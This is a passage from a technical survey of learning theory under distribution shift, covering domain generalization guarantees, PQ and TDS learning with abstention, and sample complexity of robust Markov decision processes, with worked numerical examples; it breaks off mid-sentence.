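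The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, g. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every subset, some rule has an error below τ − α on each domain in the subset and above τ on each of the others. It resembles the VC dimension, with domains in place of inputs and low or high error in place of labels. With accurate error estimates and probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the min-max rule's error exceeds τ is at most of order

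(g·log²k + log(1/δ)) / k

The proof resembles the one for ordinary learning in the realizable case, with domains in place of examples. Here g limits the number of patterns of success and failure that the class can produce. Errors between τ − α and τ count as neither success nor failure, which weakens this limit and leads to the squared logarithm.

Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that g is at most of order d·log(1/α) for a class of VC dimension d, whatever the domains are. Every class learnable in the ordinary sense is therefore learnable in this sense too.

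They also construct a case that matches this bound up to a constant factor, using cutoff rules. Rule i labels a whole number 1 if it is at least i, and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of these rules is 1, but four of them can shatter two domains when τ is 30% and α is 4 points:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on domain A | 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Error on domain B | 25% | 35% | 35% | 25% |

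In domain A, 90% of cases have input 0. All four rules label this input 0, which is wrong for 25% of all cases in the domain. The other 10% of cases have input 2 and label 1, and rules 3 and 4 get them wrong. In domain B, all four rules are wrong at input 0 for 15% of all cases. Another 10% have input 1 and label 1, and 10% have input 3 and label 0.

Shattering g domains takes 2^g rules. If we order these rules by cutoff, each consecutive pair must differ in error by more than α on some domain, so that domain must have a probability of more than α between the two cutoffs. Since each domain has a total probability of 1, this can happen for fewer than 1/α pairs per domain, so 2^g − 1 must be less than g/α. With α = 0.01, cutoff rules can shatter at most nine domains. The construction by Dwork, Hu and Shao shatters four, and both numbers grow in proportion to log(1/α) as α shrinks. Combining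 d independent copies of the construction gives the factor d.

### A complex class that needs few domains

The domain shattering dimension can also be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose each diagnostic rule in a class uses one of two formulas for common conditions and may give any answer for each of 1,000 rare conditions. The class then has a VC dimension of at least 1,000. Suppose also that at every hospital, rare conditions make up at most 5% of cases, and that some rule errs on at most 25% of cases at every hospital. The target is a guaranteed error of at most 30%, so α is 5 percentage points.

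At any hospital, the error rates of two rules with the same formula differ by at most 5 percentage points, so if one errs on more than 30% of cases, the other errs on more than 25%. The two rules therefore can't fall on opposite sides of the gap at any hospital. Shattering two hospitals would take four formulas, so g is at most 1.

In this example we can calculate the number of hospitals needed directly. Every rule that shares the good rule's formula errs on at most 30% of cases everywhere, so only rules with the other formula can exceed 30%. Suppose one of them does so at more than a tenth of hospitals. A single such hospital in the sample excludes every rule with that formula, because all of them err on more than 25% of its cases. The chance that 29 random hospitals include none is at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So 29 hospitals are enough for 95% confidence, provided each supplies enough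 records to measure the errors precisely.

Similarity between domains also keeps g small. Suppose each domain can be matched to one of N representative domains so that every rule's error differs by at most α/2 between the two. Then g is at most N.

### Most new domains, not the worst one

The promise covers most new domains drawn in the same way as the training domains. In the example, the error could still be as high as 100% at up to a tenth of hospitals. Lowering that share to 1% takes 299 training hospitals instead of 29, and no finite sample rules out failure at hospitals that are rare enough. The promise also doesn't apply if the training hospitals are research centres and the new ones are rural clinics.

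In *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed a PAC model that guarantees only a low average error over domains. This reduces to ordinary learning if the learner keeps only one example from each training domain, because those examples are independent draws from the mixture of all domains. However, a rule with an average error of 25% could make no errors on three quarters of the domains and be wrong on every example from the rest. A lower average gives more protection, since an average of 1% means that at most one domain in 30 can have an error above 30%.

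Garg and colleagues also used the grouping of data by domain to remove features that predicted well in one domain but not in another. In an experiment with web pages from several universities, this improved predictions for universities outside the training data.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the meta-distribution and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one. The two-worlds argument then shows that no learner can guarantee a fixed limit on its error. The paper instead compares the learner with the rules whose error is at most β on all k training domains. On every new domain, the learner's error must be at most ε above that of whichever of these rules does worst there. The learner must therefore do well wherever all of these rules do, but if one of them is always wrong on a domain, the bound allows the learner any error there.

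When some rule has an error of at most α on every training domain, the number of examples this takes is, up to logarithmic factors,

k·d·β / (β − α)²

Multi-distribution learning needs far fewer samples, with d and k added instead of multiplied, because the learner only has to do well on the training domains and may combine rules. Here, a combination that does well on those domains may fail on the new one. In the hardest case, only one rule does well enough on every training domain. That rule is perfect on the new domain, where every other rule does no better than a coin flip. Each of the other rules falls slightly short on just one training domain, so the learner must examine all k domains closely to find the right rule.

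The learner needs far fewer examples if the comparison also includes rules that fail on up to a share γ of the training domains. It can then draw about 1/γ domains at random and ignore the rest, so 1/γ replaces k in the formula. With d = 100, k = 500, α = 5%, β = 10% and γ = 10%, this reduces the number of examples from 2,000,000 to 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is weaker because the larger set of rules may contain one that does worse on the new domain. In the 2025 model, the same idea reduces the number of labelled examples needed but not the number of domains, and it adds γ to the share of new domains on which the rule may fail.

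Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, in the worst case, labelled data from the new domain don't reduce the number of training examples needed until those data are almost enough to learn from on their own.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

Any guarantee that holds on each training domain also holds on all their mixtures, which form the domains' convex hull. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, also consider combinations outside the hull, where the weights still sum to 1 but may be negative down to some limit. If a rule errs on 10% of one domain and 20% of another, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give an error of 25%. Some probabilities in such a combination can be negative, which would mean it isn't a real distribution, so the result is best read as a reweighting of the losses.

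In a single round, the worst combination is always one of a finite list, whether the adversary must stay inside the hull or can go outside it. The two cases differ more when the game repeats. In each round, the learner chooses a rule and the adversary chooses a combination. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that each domain's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

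Inside the hull, the best achievable regret after T rounds grows like log T, and ERM on all the rounds so far achieves it. Outside the hull, an adversary who sees each choice before responding can keep the regret per round from shrinking to zero. If the adversary must fix its moves in advance, the best achievable regret grows like √T. ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves this rate if the learner can minimize non-convex functions.

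That proviso matters because, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can make the average regret vanish outside the hull. The difference between two convex losses can have many local minima, and the proof uses such a function to encode the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network, no two of which are connected.

The optimality of ERM is consistent with the benchmark results in which specialized methods rarely beat it. But low regret over a long sequence doesn't guarantee low error on the next domain. For a single domain outside the hull, *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) gives a bound in the style of domain adaptation. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, the bound grows in proportion to the new domain's distance from the hull and to the largest discrepancy between training domains.

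### Assumptions about what stays the same

A guarantee can cover a worst-case domain far from the training data if the learner knows enough about how domains differ. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) assume that each input is a linear mixture of two kinds of features. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every domain. The spurious features predict the label differently in each training domain, and their relation to the label is reversed in the test domains, so a rule that relies on them can do worse than guessing there.

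ERM and invariant risk minimization can both fail in this way even after training on s domains, where s is the number of spurious features. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every domain. Chen and colleagues' method instead looks for combinations of features whose covariances, given the label, match across a small group of training domains. It discards everything else and repeats the process with a new group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious features, so the number of domains needed grows only with log s, which is about 7 when s is 1,000. The proof assumes unlimited data from each domain, Gaussian features and some randomness in how the spurious features vary.

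Gaussian assumptions also help in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which considers rules that can output several possible labels. Without restrictions on the domains, the relevant VC dimension is infinite and the usual uniform-convergence argument fails. But if the inputs with each label follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every domain, a finite number of training domains is enough for linear rules.

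Smoothness can play a similar role. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point. The values of such a function in a small region determine its values elsewhere, much as four points determine a cubic polynomial. The paper proves convergence rates for test inputs outside the box containing the training inputs, which depend on how smooth the function is and where the test inputs lie.

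## Can a learner promise low error under any shift if it may decline to answer?

A learner can guarantee few wrong answers on test inputs from any distribution if it may decline to answer and can examine unlabelled test inputs. The guarantee assumes that a single rule in the class correctly labels both the training and the test data. It does not limit how many test inputs the learner declines to answer. Meeting the guarantee can also take far more computation than ordinary learning, unless the training distribution is well behaved or the learner can request labels.

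### Two ways to decline

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner decline individual inputs. Their model is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

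- An input from Q has a chance of at most ε of being in S and getting the wrong label from h.
- An input from P has a chance of at most ε of being outside S.

Nothing limits how Q may differ from P. The condition on P prevents the learner from avoiding errors by declining everything. (Goldwasser and colleagues bound the sum of the two probabilities, which changes ε by at most a factor of two.)

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, offer a coarser choice. In their model, called TDS learning, the learner either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a rule for every input. The conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ, are:

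- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its rule errs on at most ε of inputs from Q.
- Completeness: if Q equals P, the learner accepts.

Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease from one measurement between 0 and 1, and every patient above some unknown cutoff is ill. The training patients below 0.4 are all healthy, those above 0.6 are all ill, and none fall in between, so the cutoff could be anywhere in that gap. Among the test patients, 30% fall in the gap.

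A PQ learner can decline the patients in the gap and answer correctly for the other 70%. It would decline almost no one from the training distribution.

A TDS learner with ε = 10% has to reject the test set. If the true cutoff is 0.4, everyone in the gap is ill, and if it is 0.6, everyone there is healthy. Any rule's error rates in these two cases add up to at least 30%, so its error is at least 15% in one of them. With ε = 20%, the learner could accept and place its cutoff at the median of the test measurements in the gap. At most half of the patients there would then be misclassified.

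### Why the learner needs the test inputs

When the rule is a single cutoff, a learner can tell from the training data alone which inputs to decline, but intervals are harder. Suppose a patient is ill only if the measurement lies inside some unknown interval, and all 10,000 training patients are healthy. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring training measurements, so a learner that declined every doubtful input would decline nearly everyone.

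Unlabelled test inputs solve this problem. The learner declines every space between neighbours that contains more than 1% of the test patients, and predicts "healthy" elsewhere. The true interval fits into one space, so at most 1% of the test patients get a wrong answer. Fewer than 100 spaces can each contain more than 1% of the test patients, and a space contains about 0.01% of the training distribution P on average, so the learner declines about 1% of P, ignoring logarithms.

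In this example, a learner with n training examples must decline about 1/(εn) of P to keep its error at ε, so the two rates are equal at 1/√n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any class of VC dimension d, a learner can keep both its error and the fraction of P it declines to about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and that for some classes no learner can do better. PQ learning therefore takes about d/ε² labelled examples, compared with d/ε for ordinary realizable learning.

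The Rejectron algorithm first fits h to the training data with ERM. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than an ε fraction of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet declined. It declines every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeats until no such rule remains. Each round removes more than an ε fraction of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true rule also agrees with h on the training data, so when the search ends, h misclassifies at most an ε fraction of the test inputs among those not declined. Rejectron never declines a training example, so by uniform convergence it will decline few new inputs from P.

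A similar guarantee holds when an adversary picks the test inputs after seeing h. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues filled half the test set with nearly identical copies of letters that a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that learns when to decline without using the test inputs, had an error rate of 77%. A simple variant of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, had a low error rate and declined few ordinary letters.

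### Turning a rejection into a test for single inputs

A PQ learner easily becomes a TDS learner. It runs with a smaller ε, checks how many fresh test inputs it would decline, and rejects the test set if there are too many. Conversely, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution yields an efficient PQ learner, even though rejecting a test set doesn't show which inputs are at fault.

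If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner can use its rule and decline nothing. If it tends to reject, it behaves differently on test inputs than on training inputs, and this difference provides a weak test for single inputs. For example, suppose the TDS learner examines three unlabelled inputs. We start with three training inputs and replace them one at a time with test inputs:

| Unlabelled inputs | Chance that the TDS learner accepts |
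|---|---|
| Training, training, training | 99% |
| Test, training, training | 95% |
| Test, test, training | 60% |
| Test, test, test | 50% |

The chance of acceptance falls by 49 points in three steps, so at least one step accounts for 16 points or more. In this example, the second replacement accounts for 35. To examine a new input, we put it second, between a test input and a training input, and run the TDS learner. On average, the learner accepts 35 points more often if the new input comes from the training distribution than if it comes from the test distribution. With m unlabelled inputs instead of three, some step still accounts for at least 1/m of the total fall, so the difference in acceptance rates is at least of order 1/m.

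### Why ordinary boosting fails

Boosting can combine many of these weak tests into a strong one, but methods such as AdaBoost reweight the data after each round and then need a new weak test for the reweighted distributions. The TDS learner provides one only if it rejects again. If it accepts, boosting has no new test, and the rule that the learner outputs is only guaranteed to be accurate on the reweighted test distribution. If some inputs make up 40% of Q but only 1% of its reweighted version, a rule with 1% error on the reweighted version can be wrong on all of them, which is an error of at least 40% on Q.

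Klivans and colleagues therefore adapt martingale boosting, which splits the inputs into regions. Each input passes through a series of levels. At each level, a weak test moves it right if it looks like a training input and left if it looks like a test input. Inputs at the same level with the same number of moves to the right form a group, and the TDS learner runs separately on each group's training and test inputs.

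- If almost no training inputs reach a group, the PQ learner declines everything in it. If almost no test inputs reach it, any answer will do.
- If the TDS learner accepts, its rule gives the answers for that group.
- If the TDS learner rejects, it provides a new weak test, which sends the group's inputs on to the next level.

Over T levels, an advantage of 1/m changes the expected number of moves to the right by about T/m, while the random variation in that number is about √T. The change is therefore much larger than the random variation once T is well above m². After about m²·log(1/ε) levels, most of the remaining training inputs are on the right and most of the remaining test inputs are on the left, where the PQ learner declines to answer.

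The regions don't overlap, so the overall error from the accepted groups is a weighted average of their separate errors. If each group's error is at most about ε, so is the overall error. In the clinic example, the weak tests gradually separate the gap, which contains only test patients, from the rest, which the TDS learner can accept.

The reduction runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. With m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the formula gives 4.6 million levels and about ten trillion groups, even without its constant factor. The TDS learner must also work for every training distribution because it runs on pieces of P, and a learner designed for Gaussian data might fail on a piece of a Gaussian.

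### What linear rules inherit from DNF formulas

The equivalence extends known hardness results for PQ learning to TDS learning. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (lists of conditions that must all hold, such as "fever and rash") would give a polynomial-time algorithm for PAC-learning DNF formulas (lists of conjunctions of which at least one must hold). Whether such an algorithm exists is a long-standing open problem.

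Suppose that patients are ill exactly when they have fever and rash, or cough and fatigue. A PQ learner for conjunctions receives the healthy patients as training data, all labelled 0, and the ill patients as unlabelled test data. The training labels fit the rules "never ill", "fever and rash", and "cough and fatigue". For a test patient with fever and rash, "never ill" gives 0 and "fever and rash" gives 1. Either answer would be wrong under one of these rules, so the learner must decline almost all such patients. The same goes for patients with cough and fatigue. But it may decline only a few healthy patients, so whether it declines accurately predicts whether a patient is ill, and the PQ learner has learned the DNF formula.

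Conjunctions are a special case of linear rules, also called halfspaces. If fever and rash are each recorded as 0 or 1, "fever and rash" is true exactly when their sum is at least 2. So no polynomial-time algorithm can PQ-learn or TDS-learn linear rules for every training distribution unless some polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn DNF formulas.

PQ learning is still no harder than agnostic learning, and for some classes, such as parities, it seems much easier. A parity rule labels an input by whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. If a new input is a sum, modulo 2, of training inputs, its label is the same sum of their labels. A PQ learner can therefore label these inputs and decline all others. Agnostic learning of parities is believed to be so hard that several cryptographic systems rely on its difficulty.

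### Queries and well-behaved training data

The problem is no longer hard for linear rules if the learner may query the label of any input before it sees the test data. In the clinic example, a learner can shrink the gap from 0.2 to about 0.0000002 with 20 queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining gap.

Klivans and colleagues estimate the weights of a linear rule on N coordinates by querying random inputs. The estimate is reliable for inputs far enough from the boundary, so the learner answers those and sets the rest aside. It then changes the coordinates so that a reasonable share of the remaining training inputs lies far from the boundary, and repeats. Each round covers at least 1/(4N) of the remaining training inputs, so about 4N·ln(2/ε) rounds are enough (212 for N = 10 and ε = 1%). The method requires someone who can label arbitrary inputs, including combinations of measurements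 that no patient has.

Assumptions about the training distribution can also make learning efficient. Klivans and colleagues showed in 2023 that TDS learning of linear rules through the origin takes polynomial time if P has mean zero, equal spread in every direction, and a log-concave density, as Gaussians do. Under such a distribution, two rules that rarely disagree have boundaries at a small angle to each other. The learner finds a rule close to the true one and checks that few test inputs could lie between the two boundaries.

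For some classes, TDS learning is much harder than ordinary learning even when the training distribution is simple. One example is the class of monotone rules on strings of N bits, where turning a bit on never changes the label from 1 to 0. Klivans and colleagues prove that when P is uniform, TDS learning of this class takes at least 2^(0.04N) training or test examples for large N, whereas ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like 2^√N.

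In their proof, the test inputs come from a random list of 2^(0.1N) strings. Either every string has label 0, or the listed strings and any string made by turning on bits in one of them have label 1. With too few examples, the learner will almost certainly see no repeated test string and no training string with label 1. The data then look as if there were no shift and every label were 0. The learner has to accept and predict 0 for most test inputs, although all of them may have label 1.

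### Iterative Chow filtering

In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) extend efficient PQ learning to more classes. They assume that polynomials of the inputs rarely take extreme values under P, which holds for Gaussians and uniform bit strings. They also assume that every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average difference under P is small. Earlier work required the average squared difference to be small, which is harder to achieve.

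The learner fits a rule f̂ to the training data and compares averages of f̂(x)·p(x) for low-degree polynomials p. These averages are combinations of the Chow parameters of f̂. A TDS learner can require them to match on training and test data, but a PQ learner can't. For example, suppose training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and f̂ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The average of f̂ is 50% on the training data and 100% on the test data. Declining enough positive inputs to change this would mean declining a large part of the training distribution P.

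The filter therefore requires only that, for non-negative polynomials, the test average is at most a fixed multiple of the training average. When some polynomial violates this limit, a region where it takes large values contains a far larger share of the test data than of the training data. The learner declines to answer in that region and repeats, applying the same check to 1 − f̂.

The guarantee doesn't require a perfect rule. Take the rule with the lowest sum of training and test error, and call its two errors λ_train and λ_test. If the learner may decline a share η of P, its error on Q, counting only the inputs it answers, is at most

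λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in the class)/η + ε

With λ_test = 1% and both training errors at 0.1%, this is 3% + ε for η = 10% but 21% + ε for η = 1%. Some penalty of this kind is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule errs on 1% of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rate of declining are both below about 3.5%.

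For DNF formulas with s terms and uniform training data, the running time is about N^(log² s) for constant error and decline rates, compared with N^√s before. This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern learners that must work for every training distribution.

### A benchmark without test labels

When no rule is perfect, it is unclear even what test error a TDS learner should aim for. Let λ = λ_train + λ_test be the joint error from the previous section, and let opt be the lowest training error in the class. The standard target is a test error of at most λ + opt + ε. Without shift, λ is twice opt, so the target is 3·opt + ε, while ordinary agnostic learning achieves opt + ε.

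Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a different quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error of h:

max over f in H of [ how often h and f disagree on Q − training error of f ]

The learner can estimate this quantity without test labels. If it is at most ε, the test error of h is at most λ + ε. The bound follows from comparing h with f*, the rule that attains λ. Wherever h is wrong on the test data, either f* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the test data exceeds the error rate of f* on the training data by at most ε.

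Suppose that all patients have the same measurements, that 30% of the training patients are ill, and that the class contains only "always ill" and "always healthy". ERM chooses "always healthy". If all the test patients turn out to be ill, its error is 100%. This equals λ + opt, since λ is 70%, the joint error of "always ill", and opt is 30%. A rule that predicts "ill" at random 30% of the time has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero, and its test error is 70%. But if 30% of the test patients are ill, as in training, the random rule errs on 42% of them and ERM on 30%.

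Stavropoulos shows that learners based on the same kind of polynomial approximation can meet the new target efficiently if they may output randomized rules. The target is strong enough for hardness results from agnostic learning to apply. For linear rules and Gaussian training data, learning takes time at least N^(c/ε) for some constant c. This bound covers only statistical query algorithms, which use the data through approximate averages.

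### Keeping the promise by declining

PQ learning limits how often the learner declines to answer only on the training distribution P. On the test distribution Q, the share of inputs it declines can be as high as ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so if the two don't overlap, the learner may decline everything. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger limit where the distributions overlap. Among inputs that are at most five times as likely under Q as under P, those the learner declines have a total probability of at most 5ε under Q.

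The error guarantee also weakens when the learner often declines to answer, because ε limits wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, not just those it answers. If ε is 2% and the learner answers only 5% of the test inputs, up to 40% of its answers can be wrong.

A TDS learner can reject a harmless shift. Suppose the training measurements cover the range from 0 to 1, the cutoff is at 0.7, and the test patients all measure below 0.5. The training data determine every test label, but the learner may still reject, because completeness requires it to accept only when P and Q are identical. A PQ learner must answer for nearly all of these patients, since no measurement is more than about twice as likely among them as in training. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also use their filter to build a TDS learner that must accept whenever the two input distributions are close in total variation.

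A learner can decline to answer mostly for one group. If 10% of test patients belong to a population missing from the training data, a learner that declines all of them still answers for 90% of patients. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases. They recommend collecting more representative training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning.

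## How much data does a worst-case policy need when actions change the situation?

A learner that can test any action in any situation may need either less data or far more for a worst-case policy than for an ordinary one, depending on the kinds of change the policy must withstand. A learner that can gather data only by acting in the training system may be unable to learn a worst-case policy at all, because the worst case can lead to situations that never arise in that system.

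### States, actions and transition laws

A treatment affects the patient's condition at the next visit, whereas a diagnosis does not affect which patient comes next. The standard model for problems where actions change the situation is the Markov decision process. At each step, the learner observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next state is random, and its distribution, the transition law, depends only on the current state and action.

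A policy chooses an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from there on, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in total. The values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

value of s = max over actions a of { reward of a in s + γ · average value of the next state }

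If we start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

In a robust Markov decision process, nature picks the transition laws from an uncertainty set around a nominal law, such as the one in a robot simulator. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case value. Most of the theory assumes rectangularity, which means that nature chooses separately for each state and action, and its choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choice for another. The values then satisfy a robust Bellman equation:

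robust value of s = max over a of { reward + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of E_P[robust value of the next state] }

Here U(s, a) is the set of laws that nature may use after action a in state s.

A single step might lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so the next state is worth 9 on average. If nature can move 0.2 of the probability, the worst case is a shift of all 0.2 from the better state to the worse one. The probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the average falls to 7.

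Rectangularity can make nature too powerful. Suppose a robot must cross two rooms, and it gets through a dry room with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.7. A leak can wet either room but not both, so the worst-case chance of crossing both is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. A rectangular set lets nature wet both rooms, which lowers the chance to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. But if nature could wet only one room, the worst case in the second room would depend on whether nature had wet the first, so the second room would no longer have a single value and the equation would fail.

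### Total variation narrows the range of values

Assume the learner knows the rewards and the size and shape of the uncertainty set, but not the nominal law. For any state and action, a simulator draws a random next state from that law. The learner draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the nominal law from them and solves the robust Bellman equation with the estimate. The goal is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible in every state.

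With S states and A actions, the ordinary problem takes about S·A/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a total variation ball of radius ρ around each transition law, the number is

S·A / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, ρ) · ε²)

They also proved a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, the robust problem therefore never needs more samples than the ordinary one, and it needs fewer once ρ exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it needs a tenth as many.

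The reason is that nature can always send the system to the worst state with probability ρ, which limits how much better one state can be than another. Let M be the highest robust value and m the lowest. In the best state, nature can move a share ρ of the probability to the worst state, so

M ≤ 1 + γ·((1 − ρ)·M + ρ·m)

The worst state satisfies m ≥ γm, because rewards aren't negative and no next state is worth less than m. Subtracting gives

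M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

which is about 9.2 in the example, whereas ordinary values can range from 0 to 100. A narrower range makes the average value of the next state easier to estimate. In the proof by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples per pair is proportional to the range divided by (1 − γ)²ε². In the ordinary problem the range contributes a third factor of 1/(1 − γ), and here it contributes at most about 1/ρ.

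This comparison uses the same ε for both problems. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but 11% of a range of 9.2. If the error must instead be a fixed share of the range, the same formula gives about eleven times as many samples for the robust problem as for the ordinary one. The robust problem therefore needs fewer samples only when the error is measured in absolute reward.

### Chi-square amplifies rare transitions

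With a chi-square ball, by contrast, nature can't give any probability to a transition that is impossible under the nominal law, so the range of values need not shrink. But it can make a rare transition many times more likely.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. The table gives its value for two nominal breakdown probabilities, with γ = 0.99. The chi-square ball has radius 1 and uses Shi and colleagues' definition, which omits the factor of one half used in the earlier table of divergences.

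| | Breakdown probability 0.01% | Breakdown probability 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 9.17 | 9.16 |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | 50.0 | 41.3 |

Under chi-square, nature can raise a breakdown probability from p to p + √(p(1 − p)), so 0.01% becomes about 1%. Confusing 0.01% with 0.02% then changes the value by almost 9, compared with 1 in the ordinary problem and 0.01 under total variation.

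An estimate of a small p from N samples is typically off by √(p/N). Nature's probability is close to √p, so the error in estimating it is about 1/(2√N), however small p is. The value changes by up to about 1/(1 − γ)² times any change in the actual breakdown probability. By this rough calculation, keeping the error in the value below ε requires N of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). In the ordinary problem, the error in the probability stays at √(p/N). Values near 1/(1 − γ) require p to be at most about 1 − γ, so N is of the usual order, 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

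Shi and colleagues proved that at a radius of about 1, the chi-square problem needs S·A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times the number the ordinary problem needs. At very large radii, the number grows at least in proportion to the radius. At radii in between, their lower bound rises and then falls as the radius grows, while their upper bound only rises, so the exact number of samples needed there is unknown.

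### Kullback–Leibler balls and the rarest transition

For Kullback–Leibler (KL) balls, the amount of data needed also depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability under the nominal law. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) finds three regimes.

When the radius ρ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, the ordinary number of samples is enough. For radii between 1 − γ and ln(1/p_min), the learner needs at least the ordinary number multiplied by

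max( 1, ρ·e^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²·(1 − γ)/p_min )

up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1, the second term is about 270. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the third term is 10,000. The best upper bound is still larger than this lower bound for some radii.

The problem becomes easier once ρ reaches ln(1/p_min), which is 9.2 for a p_min of 0.01%. Nature can then put all the probability on the worst next state that can occur, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner only has to find out which transitions are possible, which takes about S·A/p_min samples regardless of ε.

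Because p_min limits how rare an event can be, the number of samples needed grows only as 1/ε², whereas it can grow exponentially in 1/ε for KL balls in one-shot prediction.

### A smaller uncertainty set can cost more

Robustness in total variation can also add a cost. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, consider the long-run average reward per step, for systems in which this average doesn't depend on the starting state. They replace 1/(1 − γ) with the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can change the total reward relative to the long-run average. Let b₀ be the span for the nominal system and b the span for the robust problem. The number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

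S·A·min(b₀, b)/ε² if ε is larger than about ρ·b₀

S·A·(min(b₀, b) + ρ·b²)/ε² if ε is smaller

In the first case, the learner can ignore nature and still meet its target. At least one optimal policy for the nominal system has a worst-case average at most ρ·b₀ below the nominal optimum, so with ρ = 0.001 and b₀ = 10 the loss is at most 0.01. In the second case, the extra term can be much larger than the first. If both spans are 100 and ρ is 0.1, the extra term is 1,000 and the first term is 100, so the robust problem requires eleven times as many samples as the ordinary one. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a 95% success rate grew with ρ and b², in line with the formula.

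This seems to conflict with the earlier result that total variation never increases the amount of data needed. Yang and colleagues point to a difference in the uncertainty sets. The earlier work puts a ball of radius exactly ρ around every transition law, whereas they allow smaller radii, including zero, for some laws.

By the range argument, if every radius is ρ, the robust span is at most 1/ρ, or 10 in the example, because nature can send the system to the worst state from anywhere. The term ρ·b² is then at most b. If some transitions are certain, nature can't send the system to the worst state from every state. Some states can then stay far better than others even though nature still disturbs the transitions between them, so a span of 100 is possible.

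Setting some of the radii to zero only removes possibilities from the uncertainty set, but the learner may then need more data. The size of an uncertainty set is therefore a poor guide to how much data the learner needs.

### States that the training system never visits

Assuming access to a simulator that can start in any state is a strong assumption, because a robot in a laboratory, for example, starts where someone puts it and reaches other states only by moving. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) study a learner that collects data only by acting in the nominal system, over K episodes of T steps each. They measure its regret, which is the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy it used, summed over episodes.

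They prove that no learner can succeed in general. Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In the nominal system, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state at step two, one of two actions leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. Two versions of the system differ only in which action is better.

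Let p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and let nature move up to 0.1 of each transition law's probability. Nature will send the system from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1. In the bad state, it lowers the two chances of recovery to 0.8 and 0. The robust value of the whole episode is

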